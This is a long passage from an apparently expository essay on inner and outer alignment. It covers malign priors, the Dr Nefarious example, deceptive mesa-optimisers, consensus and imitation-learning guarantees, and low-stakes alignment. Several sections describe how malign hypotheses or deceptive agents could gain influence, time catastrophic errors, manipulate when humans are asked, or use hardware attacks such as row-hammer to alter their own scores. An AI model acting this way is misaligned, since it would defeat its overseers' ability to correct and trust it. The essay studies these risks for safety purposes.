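Step 2 is convincing for labels and for the probabilities of facts about the world, but less so for a network's inductive bias, which does not appear in the training loss. E and G both score 100 in the training mazes whatever the architecture. Replacing a network that detects colour easily with one that detects layout easily may change which policy training finds, but it changes neither score. Wentworth could answer that the designers wanted good scores in later mazes, and that this requires a probability that the arrow moves. But a network's bias towards G is not an estimate of that probability. In Solomonoff induction, the prior serves as a set of beliefs because its hypotheses predict the data directly. Calling a network's bias part of the objective requires a definition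 of "objective" broad enough to cover most of what determines the result of training.

### Dr Nefarious

Wentworth's main example is an imaginary villain, Dr Nefarious, who wants to manipulate other agents' models. Users ask a model that has information about him to predict what he will do. Suppose he would write a letter so persuasive that anyone who reads it sends him their money. If the model predicts the letter accurately, the users read it and send him their money. This influence is acausal because it works through the model's prediction of Nefarious, not through anything he sends.

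The model's answer gives the users information about Nefarious only if it depends on what he would do, and that dependence gives him some control over the answer. The users could avoid this problem by never asking, but good decisions may require knowing what he will do.

This looks like an inner alignment failure, because there is a hostile agent inside the model. Wentworth objects that nobody has said what the model should do instead. The users want useful information about Nefarious without giving him influence, but they don't know how to specify a goal that achieves both. If they did, they could put it in the objective, and the best-scoring model would be safe. Wentworth therefore thinks the hostile agent is only a sign that the users haven't specified what they want.

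In a second version, an AI uses a world model like Solomonoff induction, and one of its hypotheses contains a subagent that wants influence. An unrelated villain in the real world wants to manipulate the AI. The subagent and the villain simulate each other and strike a deal without communicating. The villain produces a very specific string of bits where the AI will observe it, and the subagent predicts the string perfectly. This increases the weight of the subagent's hypothesis, and in return the subagent steers the AI to help the villain.

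For example, suppose the string is 100 bits long and looks random. A hypothesis that models each bit as a fair coin toss gives the string a probability of $2^{-100}$, while the subagent's hypothesis gives it a probability of 1. The ratio of their weights changes by a factor of $2^{100}$, so the subagent's hypothesis could start with $2^{80}$ times less weight and end up with about a million times more. An honest hypothesis that also described the deal would predict the string too, but it would need extra bits to do so.

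Self-fulfilling prophecies are a simpler case. Suppose a system forecasts petrol shortages. If it announces a shortage, drivers rush to fill their tanks and one follows 95% of the time. If it announces no shortage, it is right 80% of the time. A system that maximises accuracy will announce the shortage. It needs no subagent or hidden goal to do this, and a better search would only make it choose that announcement more consistently.

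The petrol case supports Wentworth most clearly, since the objective rewards behaviour that people don't want. The deal is harder to classify because its victims may want only accurate predictions, and a prior that gave the subagent's hypothesis much less weight would provide them without any change in what people want.

Steven Byrnes, another participant, would put such cases in a third category, defence against adversaries. If a hostile AI hacked a friendly one and changed its goals, he would not call that an alignment problem. He thinks that merely imagining an adversary can also expose a system to attack. He proposed sheltering a system early in training and checking its alignment before release. Demski replied that prevention might be easier than detection, since a deceptive system would try to evade the check. Byrnes was somewhat hopeful because imagined adversaries don't usually take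 over people's minds. Linda Linsefors later suggested that this is because nobody can simulate someone smarter than themselves. Demski mostly agreed, but pointed out that people can reconstruct another person's arguments in their heads and be convinced by them.

### Both inner and outer

Demski at first welcomed Wentworth's comment and wondered whether inner alignment should be defined separately from mesa-optimiser problems. On reflection, he was mostly unpersuaded. He thought that distinguishing the quality of the objective from the quality of the search was neat, but that it separated problems people had been trying to group together.

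Demski also saw no reason why a problem had to be either inner or outer. A system's internal objective can differ from the external one, which can itself differ from what people need, and he thought both could be true of Dr Nefarious.

Wentworth accepted this in principle but argued that the two parts were not equally important, because people have to work out what they want in any case. Once they have, the only inner problem left is exploitation of the search, so correcting the outer problem removes most of the inner one. If they removed the hostile agent without correcting the objective, they would still have an objective they don't want.

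Demski answered that the dependence also runs the other way, because outer alignment in Wentworth's sense requires solving the problem that Demski calls inner alignment. Wentworth's definition makes choosing a good prior part of outer alignment, and a bad prior is exactly what Christiano worried about in Solomonoff induction and what Hubinger, in a looser form, worries about in neural networks. Demski concluded that everyone agreed the problem needed solving and disagreed only about what to call it.

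He thought the name still mattered because one can largely specify probabilities and utilities separately. The rescaled maze scores don't refute this, since they show only that one can't infer both the probability and the utility from an optimiser's choices. The designers can estimate how often arrows move by inspecting mazes, and they can decide how bad a dead end is by considering how it would affect them. If arrows move in one maze in ten, a prior of 50% would be a poor forecast, even though rescaled scores would hide the error.

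Demski distinguished the malign prior from ordinary faults in a prior because its errors are rare and catastrophic. He was unsure how far to group the agents causing these errors with agents that exploit an imperfect search.

Adam Shimi took a position between the two, agreeing that one should consider the loss, data and prior together. He accepted that the inner alignment problem would disappear if designers could choose all three so that there was a single global optimum and every other local optimum had a visibly high loss, and if the search always reached the global one. But he thought this would be about as hard as specifying exactly the result they wanted, which people generally can't do. In his view, inner alignment problems exist because there are limits to how well anyone can do outer alignment.

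Demski summarised the dispute as two cruxes, and Wentworth called this a good summary. Wentworth's crux is whether one can separate uncertainty from what a goal refers to, so that all the outer alignment issues, and no others, concern what the goal refers to. Demski's crux is whether solving outer alignment in the ordinary sense removes mesa-optimisers from a prior, so that even a perfect search would not return one.

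The second crux seems more important for anyone building a system. Designers who decide they want the robot to leave by the exit have solved outer alignment in the ordinary sense, but deciding this does not give them a prior that favours E over G. They have solved it in Wentworth's sense only if they also have such a prior, and his definition does not help them find one.

### Separating the pointer from the uncertainty

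The two came closest to agreeing on an idea that Wentworth raised. He had argued that the data and prior define what an objective refers to, because a formula $f(X,Y)$ alone cannot connect $X$ and $Y$ to things in the world (the pointers problem). But he could imagine separating this role of the data and prior from their role in expressing uncertainty. Outer alignment would then cover the objective and what it refers to, and inner alignment would cover uncertainty and optimisation together.

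Demski was "pretty won over" by this distinction. He already counted imperfect search as a kind of uncertainty, so the distinction let him describe Wentworth's search problems and Hubinger's prior problems both as faults in how a system handles uncertainty. He proposed a provisional approximation in which the pointer is the utility function and the uncertainty is the search plus the prior. He thought this was reasonable for inner alignment but very poor for studying the pointers problem.

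The maze example shows the weakness of the rough version. Let $X$ mean "the robot has left the maze" and $Y$ the time it took. If the robot learned its model in mazes where the arrow always marked the exit, the variable it uses for $X$ may track the exit or the arrow. A utility function that rewards $X$ is compatible with both, so writing down the function does not determine which one the variable points to.

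A formal version would need a pointer that keeps its meaning when the learner's model changes. For each model $M$ that the learner might use, one could try to define a translation $\tau_M$ from the states of that model to the features people care about, and give a state $s$ the score

$$u\big(\tau_M(s)\big).$$

New evidence could then change the robot's beliefs about where the exit is without changing what counts as an exit. But the designers would have to supply a translation for every model the learner might adopt, including models with concepts the designers don't have. If the learner infers the translation from examples instead, it needs a prior over translations, so the pointer again includes uncertainty. Neither Wentworth nor Demski offered a formalism. Demski said he was still waiting for one, and Wentworth thought it would need a very different approach from current machine learning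 or Bayesian theory.

Wentworth's doubts about the name "optimisation under uncertainty" are also relevant to this split. He could see how Dr Nefarious and the malign universal prior were about uncertainty, but would put Demski's examples from machine learning, such as early stopping, nearer the pointer side. These examples reminded him of Demski's work on learning normativity, which concerns how a system could learn standards that people cannot fully state. Demski thought his concept could cover both kinds of example and asked Wentworth to say more.

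The objection seems partly right, because engineers who use early stopping may have neither forecast the deployment data nor decided which errors matter most. Demski's concept covers both the forecast and the decision, but the proposed split needs to separate them.

Wentworth said he would normally expect to be the one arguing that goals and uncertainty are separable, with Demski arguing that they are not. Demski replied that both claims are true on some interpretation. This fits the maze example, where the designers can estimate probabilities and costs from different evidence, but the optimiser's choice depends only on the two combined.

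### Outer alignment at optimum

Hubinger's own classification of the malign prior changed with the definition he was using. Before his restatement of November 2020, he had defined a loss function $L$ as outer aligned at optimum if every optimal model is aligned with our goals:

$$M^{*}\in\arg\min_{M}L(M)\ \Rightarrow\ M^{*}\text{ is aligned.}$$

No system reaches the optimum in practice, but Hubinger thought the property was still valuable because Goodhart's law should cause less trouble if the loss remains a good guide at the extreme.

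He applied this definition in an overview of eleven proposals for safe advanced AI, completed in May 2020. In imitative amplification, a model learns to imitate a person who can consult the model, and he thought this was probably outer aligned. STEM AI would work only on scientific and technical problems, and in microscope AI, people would train a predictor and study what it had learned. He judged both to be probably outer misaligned, reasoning that optimal prediction requires something like Bayesian inference on the universal prior, which is probably malign.

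A reader suggested that this should count as a classic case of inner misalignment, since the designers wanted unbiased prediction and got an optimiser that only looked like a predictor. Hubinger answered that, at optimum, the question was just whether inference on the universal prior is aligned. He also accepted the reader's summary that an inner failure must involve less than optimal performance. That summary is very close to the definition Wentworth proposed later that year, which Hubinger then opposed.

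*Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum*, by Lukas Finnveden, disputes the classification. Imitating a person amounts to predicting what they will do and then doing it, so if prediction makes STEM AI outer misaligned, it should also make imitative amplification outer misaligned. Finnveden argues that it does neither. Different universal priors make different predictions, and a prior whose inhabitants lie to gain power predicts worse whenever they lie. If a model has to be right on every input it ever encounters, as one of Hubinger's footnotes requires, the best prior gives its inhabitants no opportunity to lie. But nobody can tell from training data whether a model is optimal in this sense, so Finnveden classifies the malign universal prior as an inner alignment problem.

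Rohin Shah agreed in the comments on *Prediction can be Outer Aligned at Optimum* and gave a simpler reason. Solomonoff induction is a learning process, while the definition concerns the end point of learning. With infinite data, Solomonoff induction is not malign in the usual sense, whichever universal computer it uses. The danger is that malign hypotheses take over after a finite amount of data. He still expected STEM AI to be misaligned at optimum, because a system that did the best possible science would seize computers and laboratories to do it.

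A commenter in the same thread made an argument much like Wentworth's label swap, asking whether a classifier's loss function would still be outer aligned if somebody relabelled dogs as cats, or humans as gorillas. The commenter thought that if it would, the concept was meaningless, and if it wouldn't, the original loss was not outer aligned either, because somebody could always improve its categories. Finnveden was inclined to call the bad classifier aligned but less useful. Wentworth had used the swap as an obvious case of outer misalignment, so even his clearest example depends on what one means by "aligned".

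### Two standards for the best prediction

The disagreement about prediction comes from two meanings of "optimal". Suppose a malign hypothesis and an honest one have both fitted a million observations perfectly, and the malign one has 90% of the weight. It predicts that the next bit will be 0, while the honest one predicts 1. The bit turns out to be 1.

| Standard | Best prediction | Classification of the error |
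|---|---|---|
| Fewest expected errors, given the learner's prior and data | 0, with an expected error of 10% | Outer, because the optimum itself is wrong |
| Fewest errors on the bits that actually arrive | 1, with no error | Inner, because the learner fell short of the optimum |

A learner that uses the malign prior perfectly has done everything its objective requires if the prior is part of that objective. Otherwise it has made a mistake, though it could not have known this from the data. Hubinger's verdict on STEM AI depends on counting the prior as part of the objective, but the standard in his footnote leaves it out, as does his later definition in the limit of perfect training and infinite data.

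One commenter on Finnveden's post concluded more generally that prediction is "not a well-defined optimization problem", because calculating the expected error requires a prior as well as a measure of error. Finding the most probable hypothesis under a stated prior is a well-defined problem, but its optimum may be unsafe if the prior contains malign hypotheses. Such an objective is then outer aligned only if it also discourages mesa-optimisers, so outer alignment includes inner alignment. The commenter also considered the case where the target is the average loss in deployment and the training score is a proxy for it. The target may then be harmless, and the inner alignment problem becomes one of predicting deployment well enough. This supports Demski's view that the two kinds of optimisation need different definitions, and it explains why the prior is part of the objective in the first case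 but not in the second.

Hubinger's two positions can therefore be partly reconciled by distinguishing two priors. In 2020 he took the universal prior to describe what a perfect predictor computes, which makes it part of the target. In 2021 he was discussing the bias that decides which network training finds, and he doubted that this bias was closely connected to the universal prior. A network that perfectly imitated inference on a malign prior would be an outer failure on his 2020 account, whereas a deceptive network would be an inner failure if the optimum of its loss was harmless. The distinction also fits another comment, in which he had assigned the loss and environment to outer alignment, and the inductive bias, architecture and optimisation procedure to inner alignment.

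But this does not justify Hubinger's claim that prediction objectives are outer misaligned because the universal prior is malign. If optimal means right on every input, a predictor that makes a false prediction at a critical moment is not optimal, so Finnveden's correction seems right on that definition. Demski was also right to group Hubinger with those who locate inner alignment in the prior, at least for his 2021 usage.

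Defining the optimum by what happens in deployment also has problems. For a language model trained on internet text, Finnveden had to ask what the correct continuation of a new prompt would be. If the answer came from a universal prior conditioned on the training data, almost nothing would be outer aligned. His alternatives were to ask how humans would generalise if they became very good at predicting the text, or to average over the other ways history might have gone because of quantum randomness. He thought the averaging approach was mostly well defined but contrived. Both alternatives replace the learner's prior with another distribution that somebody has to choose.

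It also matters whether errors are added up over time. If the optimum is the lowest total error over all of history, a predictor could improve its score by taking control of the world and giving itself easy questions. Finnveden preferred to require the right answer to each question separately, which he thought was closer to what ordinary training selects for. Suppose a wrong answer brings a network a small penalty but also ten easy questions. Each update still pushes the network away from the wrong answer, so he would expect it to stop giving that answer in the long run. A commenter tentatively agreed for plain gradient descent, but pointed out that an outer loop that adjusts the training settings could have the opposite effect. Requiring the right answer to each question separately still does not exclude self-fulfilling prophecies, because the petrol forecaster can make its answer to a single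 question more accurate by causing the shortage.

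## Guarantees for systems that keep learning

A better prior can keep the maze robot from following the green arrow into a dead end. A robot that keeps learning after deployment can also avoid this by asking somebody for directions when the arrow moves. Its designers then need a guarantee about its behaviour that holds while new data keep arriving and every action has real consequences. They don't need to find out whether the robot has a mesa-objective, or what that objective is.

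### The consensus algorithm

Several researchers had discussed a method for this before anyone proved much about it. Demski calls it the consensus algorithm:

1. Keep a list of leading hypotheses about the right action. A Bayesian learner could keep the hundred with the most weight, and an engineer could train a network a hundred times from different starting points.
2. If the hypotheses agree on the next action, take it.
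3. If they differ, ask a human and do what the human chooses.
4. Remove the hypotheses that predicted something else, add any others that now have enough weight, and go back to step 2.

Suppose a human guide always heads for the exit, and the robot has two hypotheses about her, E (she seeks the exit) with a weight of 0.2 and G (she seeks the green arrow) with a weight of 0.8. In the first fifty mazes the arrow marks the exit, so E and G predict the same turn at every junction and the robot moves without asking her. In the next maze the exit is on the left and the arrow is in a dead end on the right. The guide would turn left under E and right under G, so the robot stops and asks. She turns left, and the robot discards G. It has used one query and made no wrong turn, whereas a learner that followed its most probable hypothesis would have gone into the dead end.

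The prior odds are still four to one for G, but here the system asks one question instead of failing a run. If at least one hypothesis on the list is benign and always right, a malign hypothesis can only agree with it or disagree and trigger a query.

### The imitation theorem

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, proved a version of this for a learner that imitates a human demonstrator. Cohen announced the result that February in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. Earlier theory had assumed that the environment restarts, as when a driving program gets a new car after every crash. In their setting it never restarts, so one early mistake can change everything that follows.

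The demonstrator may act at random, so the hypotheses give probabilities for her actions. The imitator ranks them by posterior weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and those above it. With $\alpha=0.01$, E stays on the robot's list. With $\alpha=0.3$ it would drop off, and the robot would follow G into the dead end without asking. For each action $a$, the imitator acts alone with the lowest probability that any listed hypothesis $\pi$ gives to $a$, and it queries with whatever probability is left over:

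$$\pi_{\text{alone}}(a)=\min_{\pi\in\text{list}}\pi(a),\qquad \theta=1-\sum_a \pi_{\text{alone}}(a).$$

For example, suppose the demonstrator turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, and the list contains the true hypothesis and one that gives 50% to each. The lowest probabilities are 50% for left and 10% for right, so the imitator queries the remaining 40% of the time. It therefore turns right with probability $0.1+0.4\times 0.1=0.14$. This is 1.4 times the demonstrator's probability, or $1+\theta$ times, which is the largest increase possible at this query rate. An action that the demonstrator never takes keeps a probability of zero as long as the true hypothesis is on the list.

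The results depend on three assumptions:

- **Realisability.** The demonstrator's true policy is among the countably many policies that the imitator considers, and has a prior weight $w>0$.
- **A small enough $\alpha$.** It should be a few orders of magnitude below $w$, which the designers have to estimate. Cohen and colleagues have no general advice on how to do this.
- **Fairness.** Neither the environment nor the demonstrator reacts to whether an action came from the imitator or from the demonstrator. Only the results about events need this.

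The probability that the true hypothesis ever leaves the list is then at most $\alpha/w$, so an $\alpha$ one hundredth the size of $w$ keeps it there with a probability of at least 99%. If $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of available actions and $\theta_t$ the probability of a query at step $t$, the bound on queries is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\theta_t^{3}\Big]\le s,\qquad s=\frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\alpha^{3}}\Big(\frac{24}{w}+12\Big).$$

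Queries must therefore become rarer but need not stop. If $\theta_t$ fell as $1/\sqrt{t}$, for instance, the sum of cubes would be finite, and the imitator would still make about 200 queries in the first 10,000 steps and about 2,000 in the first million.

The main theorem concerns a bad event within the first $t$ steps. Let $q$ be its probability if the demonstrator acts throughout, and $p$ the probability that it happens under the imitator while the true hypothesis stays on the list. Each step multiplies the probability of an action by at most $1+\theta_t$, and the query bound limits how much these factors can add up to. The proof arrives at

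$$q\ \ge\ p\,\exp\!\Big[-\Big(\frac{t^{2}s}{p}\Big)^{1/3}\Big],$$

which Cohen and colleagues rearrange into an upper limit on $p$. As $q$ goes to zero, so does that limit. Nothing here requires a limit on how bad the event is, whereas earlier work assumed bounded losses.

However, the limit falls extremely slowly. With two actions, $w=0.01$, $\alpha=0.0001$ and only 100 steps, it drops below 1 only when $q$ is less than about $e^{-3{,}600{,}000}$. In practice, the theorem therefore protects against things the demonstrator would never do, but gives almost no guarantee about things she would do once in a billion years. Even the protection against things she would never do can fail if the true hypothesis has left the list, which has a probability of up to $\alpha/w$, here 1%. A smaller $\alpha$ reduces this probability but increases $s$ in proportion to $1/\alpha^3$. The paper describes the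 poor dependence on $w$ as a weakness of its approach and leaves open whether a better rate is possible.

In their toy experiment, the imitator did much better than the bound. It had to learn how a travel agent chooses restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves when the choices clearly stop matching their tastes. It had about half a million hypotheses, and $\alpha$ was $10^{-14}$. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it averaged about 487 queries per run, and no client left. A client needed a restaurant in about three eighths of the steps, so the travel agent handled roughly 4% of the requests. If all hypotheses start with equal weight, $s$ is about $2\times 10^{50}$. The experiment suggests that the bound is very pessimistic for simple problems, but the hypotheses included the true one by construction and none of them was deceptive.

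### How many questions?

In the comments on Cohen's post, Christiano described a case where the learner has to make many queries. Suppose there are $N$ hypotheses, and on each of $N$ decisions one of them disagrees with all the others. On one of these decisions, the hypothesis that disagrees is right, and following the others would be catastrophic. The learner can't tell which decision this is, so it has to query every time. The number of queries then grows as $1/w$, and Christiano thought $w$ for an accurate model of a human was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

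Cohen agreed about the worst case, and noted that his own bound was even worse, but he found the example preposterous as a description of real learning. He argued that if the first observation is a paragraph of ordinary text, at least half of the hypotheses with more weight than the truth should have predicted something else. As long as each observation halves the number of these hypotheses, the number of errors grows only with the logarithm of $1/w$. The paper also suggests starting with a long run of demonstrator actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. This helps a great deal, but perhaps not enough for Christiano's figure. A weight of $2^{-10^{14}}$ requires $10^{14}$ halvings, so if a paragraph provides a few hundred, the system would still need hundreds of billions of paragraphs.

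Once the ordinary mistakes are gone, the remaining hypotheses can all predict well, and some may contain agents that choose when to err. Kosoy sketched an algorithm for this stage. She assumed that the true hypothesis has prior weight at least $\delta$ and that the malign ones together have at most $\varepsilon$. With two actions and deterministic hypotheses, the learner adds up the prior weight of the surviving hypotheses behind each action. It takes an action if that action leads by more than $\varepsilon$ or if no surviving hypothesis supports the other. Otherwise it asks. Malign hypotheses alone can't produce such a lead, and they can't block an action with a large enough majority.

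While much more than $\varepsilon$ of weight survives, a query means that the two sides are nearly equal, so the answer removes about half of it. Afterwards every query removes at least one hypothesis, and at most about $\varepsilon/\delta$ are left. The total is roughly

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta}.$$

With $\varepsilon=2^{-20}$ and $\delta=2^{-30}$, this comes to 20 plus 1,024 queries, compared with about a billion for a bound of $1/\delta$. Christiano accepted that the sketch settled the question for deterministic humans and expected something like $\varepsilon^2/\delta^2$ for random ones. But he thought there was a significant probability that $\varepsilon/\delta$ was $2^{100}$ or more, which is more questions than any human could answer.

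So the malign prior reappears in the guarantee as the ratio $\varepsilon/\delta$. Kosoy at first argued that a large ratio would mean people probably do live in a malign simulation, but she withdrew this argument and then proposed a different prior. In Christiano's argument about the universal prior, the simulated agents gain weight by needing fewer bits to pick out the camera. Kosoy's prior would allow every hypothesis plenty of bits for that step, so needing fewer would bring little advantage. Christiano remained wary because an attacker could exploit any remaining flaw in the prior. Kosoy answered that most flaws would favour simulated universes whose inhabitants share the flaw, and that such attackers would be worse at predicting our universe.

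### Realisability and computing cost

An embedding problem arises when a learner has to model a world that contains the learner itself. Cohen wrote that imitation has none of the usual embedding problems, because the imitator can be bigger than the person it models. He added that even a learner that models the whole world could use a model of everything outside its computer, provided the computer's walls don't break.

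Demski did not think this made realisability realistic. If a brain had only 100 neurons with ten relevant configurations each, there would be $10^{100}$ brains to consider, and real brains have billions of neurons. He also doubted that the best hypothesis would never lose to a rival that predicted well by luck. The theorem addresses the second doubt, since $\alpha/w$ limits the chance that luck removes the true hypothesis from the list, but it does not address the first. Cohen and colleagues concede that realisability is infeasible in many contexts. They suggest that a close approximation to the demonstrator would plausibly be enough if it also made bad events unlikely, but they do not prove this.

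When realisability fails, statisticians call the problem misspecification. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) studies this problem in imitation learning, focusing mainly on efficiency rather than malign hypotheses.

Demski pointed out that, for neural networks, a list of 100 models needs 100 times the computation of one. If each training run independently had a 10% chance of producing a safe model, ten runs would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one, and 29 runs would have about a 95% chance. But the runs are probably not independent. If the method either works or doesn't, a hundred runs are little better than one, and all hundred networks may produce the same wrong action.

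### Who controls the questions

Demski considered another objection decisive. Although a malign hypothesis can't choose the robot's action, it can control when the robot asks for advice by disagreeing. It could make the robot ask when the human is likely to answer badly, or when the delay itself does harm. His deliberately silly example is a self-driving car that asks for advice in the middle of an emergency manoeuvre. Asking always affects the world a little, and a clever enough planner might find a moment when that small effect leads to a catastrophe.

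The fairness assumption excludes these cases. A car that swerves one second late because it had to ask does not get the same result as one that swerves at once, so the environment's response depends on who chose the action. The advisor can break the assumption too, as when a guide gives worse answers because someone woke her at night. Kosoy's sketch also assumes that asking can't turn safe behaviour into unsafe behaviour, and she remarked that this "can and should be questioned". The objection therefore doesn't invalidate the proofs, but it means they don't apply in many of the situations where people would want to use them.

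Waiting for a safer moment to deploy doesn't help much. Demski noted that if the hypotheses are programs of up to $l$ bits, two of them can agree for an uncomputably long time before differing. The bound limits the number of queries but not their timing. If the arrow first moves in the five-billionth maze, that is when the robot will first ask about it, so somebody has to be available to answer for as long as the robot runs.

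Christiano also worried that many systems might stop and ask at once. In a world that depended on trillions of robots, people could not let them all wait for instructions. Kosoy would avoid building such a world at first and use a single AI project to work out how to organise it.

### A good average and one catastrophe

A bound on regret, the gap between a learner's total result and that of the best comparison policy, is a different kind of guarantee. It doesn't require the true process to be on a list, but it adds up losses over time. Like the mistake bound for a weighted vote, it doesn't determine when mistakes happen, and it also doesn't determine how large each one is. A total regret of 1,000 points over a million decisions could come from 1,000 one-point mistakes that each delayed a visitor by a minute, or from a single 1,000-point mistake that injured somebody.

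A bound that grows as $\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ decisions also grows in proportion to the largest loss that a single decision can cause. If that loss is one point, the bound for a million decisions is about 1,000 points. If it is 1,000 points, for an injury, the bound is about a million points, which allows a thousand injuries.

Christiano's *Low stakes alignment* assumes that the situation is low-stakes, meaning that people care very little about any small number of decisions, so only average behaviour over long periods matters. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system outputs $y$ at time $t$ and is aligned from then on, and let $\rho$ be the largest difference that one output can make to it. Let $k$ be the number of steps before new data can influence the system. The goal is for the system's total utility over $T$ steps to fall short of an aligned system's by at most about $\rho k\sqrt{T}$.

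The definition of $U_t$ lets him split the total loss into single decisions. Take $k=1$, and let $y_t$ be the system's output and $y_t^{*}$ an aligned system's output. Being aligned from the next step on is the same as choosing $y_{t+1}^{*}$ next, so $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^{*})=U_t(y_t)$, and the sum telescopes:

$$U_0(y_0^{*})-U_T(y_T)=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\big[U_t(y_t^{*})-U_t(y_t)\big].$$

The right-hand side is an ordinary regret. If the designers had a perfect objective, the losses were convex, and the comparison was with a fixed aligned model, gradient descent on the incoming data would keep this regret within the required bound.

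In the maze, a robot that follows G loses 100 points the first time the arrow moves. The engineers add that maze to the training data, without having had to foresee that arrows move. If retraining takes five mazes, the robot can lose 500 points before G disappears. This is why Christiano thinks the low-stakes setting leaves mainly outer alignment to solve. A deceptive agent can still turn on its designers, but no single moment is valuable enough to wait for, and retraining changes the agent before it can do much damage. If the dead end contains a pit, the low-stakes assumption fails, because later training cannot recover the robot.

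The argument is less complete for real networks, whose losses aren't convex. Christiano expects a similar bound if gradient descent can find the aligned model about as easily as an unaligned one, and says the experiments he knows of broadly fit this. He also warns that low stakes don't guarantee safety. If people can't understand what their AI systems are doing, the world could get worse in thousands of small steps, none of which anyone notices in time. A good enough objective would have to prevent this, and he regards finding one as the main difficulty. Whether the stakes are low also depends partly on the world, since an AI that can seize control of resources or corrupt its own retraining makes them high, whatever its designers intended.

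### Kosoy's regret bounds and the two kinds of daemon

Kosoy wants a bound that holds even when some actions, which she calls traps, are irreversible. No such bound exists for an ordinary learner. If a robot must choose between two unmarked doors, one of which hides a pit that would destroy it, any rule for choosing has an even chance of losing all future reward. The rule's expected regret therefore grows in proportion to $T$.

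*My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* describes Kosoy's programme as a search for a precise statement of what people want from an AI and a proof that some algorithm satisfies it. The programme includes delegative reinforcement learning, in which the learner can hand a decision to a human who may know which action is safe. It also includes infra-Bayesianism, her theory of learning when the learner can model only parts of the world, which is meant to loosen the realisability assumption. Kosoy has argued that most deliberate catastrophes can also be seen as cases of ignorance. For example, if a malign hypothesis steers the learner into a trap, the learner did not know that the hypothesis was false.

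Her main exception is what she calls a non-Cartesian daemon, which acts outside the system's intended channels of input and output. A Cartesian daemon stays within those channels, like a hypothesis that predicts well for years and then gives one false answer. Demski's example of a non-Cartesian daemon is a model that carries out a row-hammer attack, reading some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells change. Such a model could alter its own score or use a security hole to reach the outside world.

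None of the theorems above covers this, because they all assume that a hypothesis can affect the world only through its predictions. The consensus algorithm may make the problem worse. It has to run every hypothesis on its list to get its predictions, so a program that attacks the hardware will already have run by the time the algorithm detects a disagreement. Kosoy has mentioned homomorphic encryption as a defence, since it lets a computer process data that it can't read. She has also suggested that an untrusted AI could supply a formal safety certificate with each action, so that people would need to trust only the checker. The certificate would protect against unsafe actions, but not against attacks on the hardware while the AI is choosing an action.

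### A definition or a replacement

These guarantees do not define inner alignment in the sense of "Risks from Learned Optimization". A planner whose mesa-objective differs from the base objective could stay on the imitator's list for ever, predict the demonstrator perfectly and never get an opportunity to do anything else. Conversely, a robot with the correct goal of reaching the exit fails to imitate the guide if its map is wrong.

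For safety, the guarantees may be a better target than the original definition. Demski calls an operational definition tight if it includes more than necessary, so that ruling out what it describes also rules out the danger. His first example is generalisation accuracy, since a strong enough guarantee of it would exclude every treacherous turn along with many harmless errors. The imitation theorem is similar because, if the guide would never have entered the dead end, it doesn't matter whether a planner, a reflex or a coincidence would have sent the robot there. The theorem corresponds to the condition of no generalisation error in Wentworth's restated proof, but adds stated assumptions and a number of queries.

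Whether the designers get what they want then depends on the demonstrator, because the robot may walk into lava if she would have. Christiano was interested in the theorem mainly as a way to imitate a large tree of humans who consult one another, which would be more capable than one person. He thought that even a perfect imitation of the tree probably wouldn't be aligned. A commenter on Kosoy's approach raised a related difficulty. One of Kosoy's schemes needs humans to give well-calibrated estimates of how likely a plan is to succeed, and it is unclear whether a failure there would count as inner, outer or neither. Christiano considers the terms "inner" and "outer" alignment useful for intuition but too imprecise to define research problems, and prefers to divide the work into low stakes and catastrophes.

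This kind of guarantee also applies to only one of Demski's two settings. A fixed-objective search already has all the information the guide could supply, so a bound on queries can't help when the search returns a bad candidate.

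## What counts as an inner optimiser

Cohen's imitation theorem holds whatever the hypotheses contain, so applying it doesn't require examining them. But a definition that compares a learned objective with the base objective requires a way to decide which models have a learned objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization* counts a model only if it runs an internal search guided by an explicit objective. Other researchers count models that steer towards outcomes without searching, models that keep learning after training, or any model that behaves as if it had a goal. These broader definitions cover more of the systems that could do harm, but they are less useful for predicting what such a system will do next.

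### Mesa-search and mesa-control

In 2020 Demski divided mesa-optimisers into two groups. A mesa-searcher searches through possibilities and picks one. A mesa-controller moves towards an outcome step by step without trying out alternatives, as a thermostat or a guided missile does. This division applies the distinction from *Selection vs Control* to the inside of a trained model. The 2019 definition covers only mesa-searchers.

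For example, suppose that in the training mazes a draught always comes in through the exit. One robot keeps a map, works out the length of several routes and takes the shortest, so it is a mesa-searcher. Another robot turns towards the draught at every junction and never represents a route. The two may make the same turns in training. If someone opens a window in a dead end, the second robot will follow the draught there as skilfully as before, much as policy G walks to the moved arrow. By the 2019 definition it has no mesa-objective, so it cannot be inner misaligned.

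Demski saw two advantages in the narrow definition. A searcher is probably more dangerous, because its model of the world could include the training process and so help it plan to deceive that process. Searchers may also be easier to exclude in theory, because searching takes time and a strong enough penalty on running time might favour a model that stores the answers instead. A time penalty would not exclude the draught-follower, which does hardly any computation at each step. Researchers could therefore solve the problem as the 2019 paper states it and still have a problem in practice, though Demski stressed that solving it would be significant progress.

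The narrow definition may exclude people. One critic pointed out that a person making a decision usually weighs three or four options at most, and that heuristics have already done most of the selecting by the time those options come to mind. The critic also doubted that anyone could extract a coherent reward function from a human brain. If this is right, people don't meet the 2019 paper's definition, even though the paper uses them as its existence proof. A reader replied that people who plan an elaborate attack must surely search through plans, and that people's choices keep training the heuristics that supply their options. The critic allowed that listing one's options with their costs and picking the cheapest would count as search, but said that walking around, looking for food or talking to somebody would not.

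The critic's other example was a small network trained to open chests, each of which uses up one key. Where keys are scarce, most of the task is finding them, and the network may learn to follow the wall until it sees a key and then move towards it. It maximises only the score of its next move, at its output layer. In a maze full of keys, it would keep collecting them, as a planner that valued keys would. It seems odd to call only one of these two cases an inner alignment failure.

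One co-author of the 2019 paper replied that the claim about search mattered less than the paper's claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the criterion that selected the system. The claim about goals depends on some notion of a goal, but not on search. The co-author conceded that the two claims had become badly mixed up, and was happy to drop the assumption that agents are optimisers. But the co-author did not want to give up talk of goals altogether, and expected solutions to depend on some definite view of how agents are built.

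### Learning with frozen weights

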